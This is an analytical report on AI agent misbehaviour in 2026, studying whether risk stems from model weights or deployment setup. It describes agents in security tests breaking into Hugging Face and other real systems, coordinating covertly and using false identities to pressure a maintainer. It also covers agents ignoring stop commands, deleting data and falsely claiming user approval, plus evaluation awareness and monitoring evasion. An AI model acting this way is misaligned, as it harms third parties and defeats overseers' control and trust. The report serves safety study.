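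These figures do not establish that configuration matters more than the weights, even though 100-fold and 25-fold are both larger than 12-fold. They come from different tests and count different things, and the configuration figures are the largest reductions found. Deliberately tempting scenarios are also weak evidence of how often such temptations arise in everyday work.

### When a model suspects a test

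A model may notice that it is being tested, which weakens all these results. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended).

The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test, from "evaluation invariance", how consistently it behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model that recognised every test could still be trustworthy if its behaviour were perfectly invariant.

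Anthropic has tried to measure when awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activity connects awareness of a test to something the model chose or did. As cheema reports, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The 3.1% result is therefore hard to interpret, because Mythos 5.2 may have better habits than Mythos 5 or may more often have recognised that it was being tested.

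Discarding the runs in which the model suspects a test would not help much. If that happens in 96% of 1,000 runs, only about 40 remain. Even if the model never misbehaved in those 40, a tester could rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7%, with 95% confidence. The model might also have suspected a test in some of them without saying so.

Models do not always behave better when they suspect that a situation is simulated. In an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack the systems of real people unconnected with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models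 behaved similarly. A model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not excuse a bad result, since it may wrongly believe the same in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such results as important evidence of misalignment.

This could make the 100-fold result harder to interpret. A bare harness with a list of hacking exercises looks like a test, and a model may treat it as a game whose goal is to break into things. ChatGPT's system prompt may make the same exercises look more like a real person's request. Some of the improvement might then come from what the model believes about its situation, and a customer's unusual harness could undo that part without removing any safeguard. OpenAI's announcement does not show whether this happened.

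One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, by researchers at OpenAI, found that models identified their situation as an evaluation about as often in simulated deployment as in production, unlike in traditional tests. The simulation was also better at predicting how often a new model would misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models, its predictions were more accurate than those based on the previous model's record in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than those based on tests with deliberately difficult prompts in all 4. These samples are small, and simulating past use is less useful for untried configurations, which worry critics of public models most.

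External monitoring might catch misbehaviour that tests miss, but it is also becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. An external safeguard that works with today's models may therefore work less well after a customer upgrades only the model.

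### A loss-of-control score for 13 models

Researchers mostly test one kind of misbehaviour at a time, which leaves open how much the results mean together. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, combined many such tests into a single score for each of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. They used 29 tasks to measure 13 aspects of behaviour, which they grouped into three factors:

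- Misaligned motive covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking people's approval at the expense of truth or safety).
- Harm-enabling capability covers working without supervision, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Monitoring evasion covers awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

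The overall score is the product of the three:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

A model with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, would have an overall score of 0.24. Halving any one factor would halve the total, and a model with no misaligned motive would score zero however capable it was. Bengio and colleagues similarly hold that a severe loss of control needs several conditions at once. However, their third condition is an environment that provides the opportunity, while the third factor here is the model's own ability to escape notice. The formula has no separate term for what the agent can reach or what it has permission to do there.

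To test whether the score predicts anything, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 cases each. The scenarios covered agents that alter their own training, undermine rival agents, pursue hidden aims, or work together to get around restrictions. An agent failed a case only if it achieved the harmful objective and got past a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That is high, but the estimate is imprecise because there are so few models. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and the true uncertainty may be wider because five of the models belong to the same family. When the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation fell to 0.57, which means that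 a straight line accounts for about a third of the variation. The score is therefore more useful for identifying which models are riskier overall than for predicting what a particular model will do in a particular situation.

Some of the bad behaviour in the scenarios also comes from their instructions. In one example, an agent analysing malicious software had a system prompt with an instruction to keep a hidden copy of the dangerous part. The agent kept the copy and left it out of its report. This shows that the model would follow harmful instructions and conceal the result, but it is weaker evidence that the model would form such an aim by itself.

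Capability alone did not explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. This supports the idea that a model's weights affect more than its capabilities.

The framework mainly compares models rather than configurations, though it does vary one setting by running three of the Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Reasoning made them more capable but also strengthened their misaligned motives, which fits OpenAI's finding about reasoning effort. The researchers also reduced failures by fine-tuning to target a model's motives and monitoring for evasion. But the main ranking does not show whether a model that does well would still do well with other tools, wider permissions or a different system prompt.

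### An experiment that would separate the two causes

Answering that question would require testers to run the same weights in many configurations and then repeat every configuration with other weights. Suppose they chose five models and gave each of four settings two options: few tools or many, narrow permissions or wide, a bare system prompt or a careful one, and external safeguards off or on. That makes 2⁴ = 16 configurations and 80 combinations of model and configuration. The results would fit an equation of this form:

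log(rate of misbehaviour) = average + effect of the weights + effect of the configuration + interaction

The interaction is the part that depends on the particular combination of model and configuration. If it is close to zero, a safeguard reduces every model's rate by the same factor, and testing models in one configuration shows how they would rank in the others. If it is large, no single figure can describe how much of the risk comes from the weights. The invented figures below illustrate both cases.

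| | Bare setup | Production setup |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 0.4% |
| Newer model, if the production setup helps both equally | 4% | 0.04% |
| Newer model, if the production setup helps it less | 4% | 2% |

In the second row, the newer model is ten times safer in both setups. In the third row, it is ten times safer in the bare setup but five times more dangerous in production. Someone who tested both models only in the bare setup could not tell which row applied.

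The experiment would have to be large, because good safeguards make misbehaviour rare. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 runs would produce about ten events, so testing 80 combinations with 10,000 runs each would take 800,000 runs. At 28 cents a run, AISI's estimate for some cybersecurity tasks on DeepSeek V4-Pro, this would cost about $224,000. That is cheap for a developer, though longer tasks and more expensive models would cost far more. Testers could halve the cost by running only eight well-chosen configurations per model. They could still estimate the effect of each setting, but could no longer tell some interactions between settings apart, and the dispute is mostly about interactions.

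Researchers would also have to record how often the model suspected a test in each combination. A careful system prompt might reduce misbehaviour by making the rules clear or by making the test more obvious, and only clearer rules would be much use to a customer. Siren's comparison of mitigations already covers part of this design by varying instructions, reporting tools and checks on actions. Outsiders can do the rest with open-weight models, because they control every part of the system. For hosted models, they would need the developer to switch off its filters and monitoring for the tests.

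## The summer 2026 testing incidents that involved public models

In the summer of 2026, developers and outside testers ran models with these protections off in cybersecurity tests, to find out the most that each model could do. In some runs, agents broke into the systems of real companies or tried to deceive real people, although nobody had asked them to. Some of these agents ran on models that the public could already use, and others on models that have never been available to customers. Although unplanned, the incidents are the closest thing yet to a real-world trial of public models in a riskier configuration.

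### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that AI agents had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face did not know which model powered them. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own.

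The agents had been attempting the 898 hacking exercises in ExploitGym, in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment. The company had left out its usual production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the exercises had never been solved, and some may be impossible. But the agents rarely gave up, and many began looking for ways to cheat.

According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. Fortune reports that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

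OpenAI at first attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". In its technical report, OpenAI later corrected the implication of "pre-release", describing the second model as a research prototype that it never intended to release. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running this prototype carried out the principal break-in.

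GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server by repeating an attack that another agent had worked out, but its attempts to go further failed. Another copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models. Others created a repository on Hugging Face's site and altered a repository at another company. All of these agents ran without the filters that customers get.

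On 19 July, agents running a different internal model gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. That model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release, but its later training differed.

This account of which model did what comes from OpenAI, which sells GPT-5.6 Sol and so has an interest in the blame falling elsewhere. OpenAI did let outside investigators work at its offices for six days on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR took no payment. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the earlier training runs and the later break-in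 to OpenAI's own systems.

### How separate agents came to work together

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they found a place to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They divided up the work, asked each other for help and shared what they found. Each run had its own computing budget, so together the agents could use far more computing power on one problem than OpenAI had allowed any single agent.

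Agents also took on each other's goals, as agents had in some of the laboratory experiments with combined models. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent hesitated because Hugging Face was not the target it had been given. Another agent then posted a message that set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, and the first agent continued. But some agents read the messages and declined to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others got in each other's way.

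The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the answer to their exercise by cheating, but they had read online that the scoring program also checked how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this sooner. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but decided they did not need to stop them. In early July the company rebuilt the affected system for other reasons, which deleted the message board, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July. OpenAI did not get the alert that led it to discover what was happening until 19 July, and it began stopping the test runs that day.

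This was a deviation under Stix and colleagues' definitions, because the known damage was small on a national scale. It was more persistent than the deletion at PocketOS, but the main difficulty was noticing what the agents were doing. Once OpenAI understood the problem, its staff could still end the runs, remove the agents' accounts and restrict access to the prototype's weights.

### The AI Security Institute's test

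On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had spent up to three days acting against real people and organisations during a test on simulated computer networks. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

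In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to real people to try to get them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

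GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder, and both came from a single run. According to OpenAI (2026), the model used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public, and it opened accounts with outside providers. It also put attack code meant for the simulated network on a server open to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that anyone connected to it.

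The test conditions were permissive, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The instructions listed which networks the agents could attack but did not cover what they could do on the internet. A mistake in some of the prompts led agents to conclude that the exercise had no legitimate solution. That mistake cannot fully explain their behavior, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

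The figures allow a rough comparison between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally likely to misbehave, there would be only about a 2% chance of a split this unfavourable to Mythos 5. But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they were not entirely so. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from one long effort by a single agent. The lack of incidents in the other five models is weak evidence, because they had only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 20% of runs would still have a 13% chance of completing nine without an incident.

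### Whether the public could use Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026. Like the later 5.2 versions, they share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose filters pass most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic suspended access to both models soon after launch and later restored it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the return of the company's two most advanced models to 1 July, more than three weeks before AISI's test began.

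The public could therefore use the weights at the time, but AISI was right that the configurations it tested were not commercially available. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the filters, and Anthropic said that in those sessions the model performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. If a Fable 5 customer had given the model AISI's exercise, however, the filters would have interfered with it.

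The test configuration was not very unusual, though. The vetted organisations used Mythos 5 for real work, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that it runs without cybersecurity filters for them too. They would only have had to give it internet access and a difficult task to come close to AISI's setup.

### Anthropic's own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

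In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. A misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company, gave the model internet access, even though it had been told in the prompt that it had none. The models ran without cybersecurity filters but had gone through their normal safety training.

| Model | Outcome | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
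|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took login credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's web application | Stopped after concluding that the company was real |
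| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 | Anthropic has not yet investigated in depth |

Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic normally runs these tests before it releases a model, so the public may not have had Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 at the time of the incidents. But customers did get both models, and Mythos 5's weights reached the wider public as Fable 5.

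In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and the newest had stopped by itself. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

Several experiments led to the change. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. When they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added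 clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it carried on in most of the repeats.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that average includes many runs in which the model may never have had a way onto the internet. The rate can be much higher in a rare configuration. When Anthropic later simulated a similar exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of cases, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

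OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, which it did not name, had broken into a real website during another of Irregular's exercises. Meta had a comparable incident with a model still in development, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

### The case that the danger lies in new models

The internal prototype did the worst damage. It found previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software, while GPT-5.6 Sol mostly repeated what other agents had discovered. Claude's break-ins used basic techniques. On this evidence, the unreleased prototype was more dangerous than the public GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was no larger.

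There is also good evidence that the prototype's behaviour came from its training, since OpenAI found that similar conduct increased during one of the training runs behind it. Anthropic tested the effect of such training by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning on 80 tasks that it could cheat at. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the original model nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

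Both companies have since checked whether the protections in their products would have stopped the incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic tested Fable 5's filters on its three main incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three. The developers ran these tests themselves, after they knew what to look for, but a filter designed to stop hacking should be able to recognise it in an agent's actions.

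Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts the agents' behaviour was especially mysterious. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm.

### The case that public weights are part of the problem

The argument that production safeguards prevent such behaviour has the same weakness as OpenAI's hundredfold result, because another configuration may lack those safeguards. Testers got the behaviour of summer 2026 from GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 without retraining either model. They turned off some filters, set a very hard task and left an internet connection open, sometimes by accident.

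OpenAI has since measured how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in such conditions. It placed tempting, off-limits targets near the hardest ExploitGym exercises. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests. AISI had found a lower rate in July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, all five leading models that AISI tested tried to cheat in 8 to 14% of its cybersecurity evaluations, and about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs attacked a system other than the intended target. That is roughly 4 to 7% of all its runs. These tests count different things, but they suggest that how often the same weights overstep can vary greatly with the task and setting.

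Mythos 5 gives even more reason to doubt pre-release tests. Before its launch, an automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic later acknowledged that its testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 an outlier, which is somewhat reassuring about other models, but it discovered this only after releasing the same weights to the public.

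Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, notes that models from different developers behave similarly. He told Scientific American that the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behaviour and still cannot. If a quirk in one company's training were the cause, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would be less likely to both behave this way.

The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the extra danger seems to have come from how OpenAI trained it rather than from a much larger network. In principle, somebody could give a sufficiently capable open-weight model similar training after its release. That would take skill and a lot of computing, and nobody has shown that it would produce the same result. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and users of the open models will not need a developer's permission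 to run them without filters.

The incidents are strong evidence that a public model may not stay within its instructions in a new configuration, but much weaker evidence that public models could cause a severe loss of control. Every agent was working on an assigned exercise, and people were able to stop the runs once they noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol's worst actions also relied on discoveries by other agents, so it is unclear how far it would have got alone. That is little reassurance for a business that runs a public model alongside a more capable one, because the public model could use the other model's discoveries in the same way.

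### The UN panel and its critics

In September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the Hugging Face incident. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. The panel concluded that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide their actions. It also warned that stopping the agents in this incident does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

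The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It described approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, but did not recommend policies. It pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. The summer's events support this, since Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one.

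Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the panel's whole approach. In their view, the system did what its makers built it to do. OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were to be expected. They think the panel turned a failure of security and oversight into a technical puzzle about the model, and that ordinary corporate liability is already reason enough to act. They also warn against treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of intentions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the word "rogue".

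OpenAI missed signs of trouble for weeks, Anthropic relied on a sandbox that neither it nor its partner had properly checked, and AISI had no live monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them.

However, poor oversight cannot explain why different models behaved differently in the same conditions. In OpenAI's test with the tempting targets, GPT-5.6 Sol went for them more than half the time and the newer Astra never did. Anthropic's replication also produced very different rates for its older and newer models. Astra may have recognised the test, but such gaps would be surprising if the environment alone determined the behaviour. The models' weights evidently mattered too, though this does not imply that the models have human motives.

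Tucker and colleagues could reply that companies are still responsible because they choose how to train their models as well as how to contain them. That seems right, and it fits the panel's evidence better than either side suggests. Responsibility is harder to assign for public models, because the company that trained the weights may have had no say in the permissions, filters and monitoring that a customer chose.

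### A pause aimed at new models

OpenAI's main response concerned models it had not yet released. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI acted for two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It also stopped all use of the prototype and the models derived from it.

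This order of priorities was reasonable because the prototype had done most of the damage and its training appeared to be a cause. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, and OpenAI kept selling it throughout. OpenAI could defend this on the grounds that its products had protections the test lacked. Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work, but neither was stopping.

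Some of the new measures covered models that the public could use. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI began to require monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all internal training and evaluations that involve tools. It extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra. If the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding product, Codex, the user may have to review it before the agent continues. If the monitor flags an action by an agent that a business has built on OpenAI's programming interface, the agent stops.

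Anthropic paused some of its own training and temporarily suspended its outside cybersecurity tests. It asked testers who use models with reduced filters to isolate those models from the internet, check that each exercise has a solution, state clearly what is out of bounds and monitor every run. These rules do not apply to customers of filtered models such as Fable 5. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing equivalent guidance for organisations already using Mythos 5 without cybersecurity filters.

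## What agents built on public models have done in ordinary use

People mostly ask agents to do things like fix code, sort email or tidy files, and few ask them to hack anything. When an agent does something alarming, some users post a screenshot. Nobody has a complete record of how agents behave in everyday work, but these posts provide a partial one.

### A search of posts on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, and AISI funded the project. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may meet only part of that definition, such as an agent openly disobeying its user or hiding what it has done.

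The search had four stages:

1. The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read those posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9. It gave 895 of them a score of 5 or more.
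4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. One deleted inbox accounted for 112 posts.

The score measures the strength of the evidence, not the harm. A 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one. A 7 requires evidence that would concern a sceptical expert and clearly rules out ordinary error. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. About 4% therefore scored 7 or higher.

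Shaffer Shane and colleagues rated harm on a separate scale, from 0 for none to 6 for global and irrecoverable damage. Level 3 covers harm that takes unusual effort or expertise to repair. They found no catastrophic incidents and describe most of the harm as limited, minor or easy to reverse.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus. That agreement is respectable, but 52 posts are too few to detect a small error rate, which could still produce many false reports in a search this large. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a 5 or more to 1 in 500 of the posts it read, those mistakes would make up about 370 of the 895 reports.

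### What the agents did

Many of the posts are about coding agents, and the behaviour in them ranges from petty to destructive:

- An agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents, deleted or archived hundreds of its user's emails and ignored several commands to stop.
- Claude published a website without permission, deleting files as it did so, and then falsely said that the user had approved it.
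- OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a file to disk although its user had set it to read-only.
- An agent running a model from the Chinese company Moonshot pretended for seven hours to be Claude Opus.
- For months, xAI's Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

The incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent submitted a change, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instructions to do anything like this.

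Other incidents did more damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a production system that held two and a half years of students' work. Google's Antigravity, another coding tool, erased a user's whole drive when asked to clear a cache. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury gave about $270,000 of tokens to a stranger who had asked for far less. An internal coding tool at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

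Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that these more damaging cases are the hardest to attribute to scheming. An agent that misreads an instruction, or fails to foresee what a command will do, can cause the same damage as one with aims of its own. They found no cases of models deliberately underperforming on tests or faking good behaviour in training, though neither is likely to show up in everyday use.

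### Why 698 out of 183,420 is not a rate of misbehaviour

Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4%, which is roughly the share of suspicious-looking posts that remained after the researchers read them more strictly and removed duplicates. It doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because that would require dividing by the number of times people used them, which nobody outside the AI companies knows.

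The count depends on three things:

incidents found = agent runs × rate of misbehaviour × share that users post and researchers find

The 698 incidents are consistent with very different rates, depending on how many times people ran agents in those five months. Suppose the search found 1% of all such incidents, so that the true total was 69,800. The rate would then be about 1 in 14,000 runs if people ran agents a billion times, or about 1 in 1.4 million if they ran them 100 billion times.

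The posted cases are also not typical, because people post what surprises them and rarely share routine successes. Many firms forbid employees to publish their work, and X has an unusually large share of programmers and AI enthusiasts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than they found, but they can't say by how much.

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. But if the number of runs had tripled and the share of runs that users posted had risen by 60%, the count would have risen 4.8-fold without any change in how agents behaved.

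The researchers tried to correct for growing attention by comparing the rise in incidents with the rise in two kinds of post. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents grew much faster than complaints in general. In a regression on daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month. When the researchers controlled for both kinds of post, growth was still statistically significant, but the reported coefficient implies a slower pace of about 27% a month.

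This is a reasonable correction for people talking more about AI, but not for people using agents more. Several new agentic models and OpenClaw came out in those months. A person who moves from a chatbot to an agent gives the model more chances to do damage, and a screenshot of an agent's log is better evidence than a screenshot of a chat. Both would increase the number of well-evidenced incidents faster than the number of complaints. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the models' propensities from wider use or changes in reporting.

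Later counts have fluctuated. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLTR's monitoring project, the centre recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, slightly below the 319 of February and March. The news about Hugging Face broke in mid-July and may have made users more likely to report what their own agents did.

The number of incidents recorded also depends on where researchers look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July. CLTR recorded about twice as many in July alone, although it was looking for only one kind.

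### How PocketOS lost its database

The data deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is easier to analyse than most of the incidents in these posts because there are several accounts of it. The firm's founder, Jeremy Crane, posted one on X the next day as lifeof_jer, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the firm's cloud provider.

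The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers try out changes, according to the AI Incident Database. It had no need to touch live data. Three things then combined to turn a mistake into a 30-hour outage.

The model contributed by deciding, without checking first, to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. Crane reports that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken, so it had instructions against this sort of action.

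The agent could carry out the decision because the token it used, a kind of password that one program presents to another, covered live storage. If the token had covered only the staging environment, Railway's system would have refused the request.

A single request deleted both the database and the backups attached to it, so PocketOS could not simply restore the previous day's copy. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Railway's interface greatly amplified the agent's error in this way. With a recent backup stored elsewhere, the firm might have recovered within hours.

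Crane blamed "systemic failures" at the two companies that supplied the tools. He had just lost a database, so he had an obvious reason to blame the suppliers, and his own firm had chosen to run an agent where it could reach such a token. Still, the sequence of events supports much of his complaint, since a tool that can delete a firm's data and backups together is also dangerous when a tired employee uses it.

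The agent's "confession", which attracted much of the attention, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The model wrote it when someone asked for an explanation, and a model's stated reasons do not always match the process that produced its behaviour. The confession is more useful as a list of rules that failed to prevent the deletion.

An accident like this requires several failures at once, so agents make the underlying mistake more often than visible disasters occur. Suppose an agent attempts an unwanted deletion in 1 of 10,000 runs, 1 firm in 10 gives it an access token that covers live data, and 1 in 5 of those firms keeps its backups where the same request will delete them. If these are independent, a disaster occurs on average once in 500,000 runs, and the agent makes the mistake 50 times as often. A firm that loosens its permissions can therefore have many more disasters with the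 same model.

### A social network for agents

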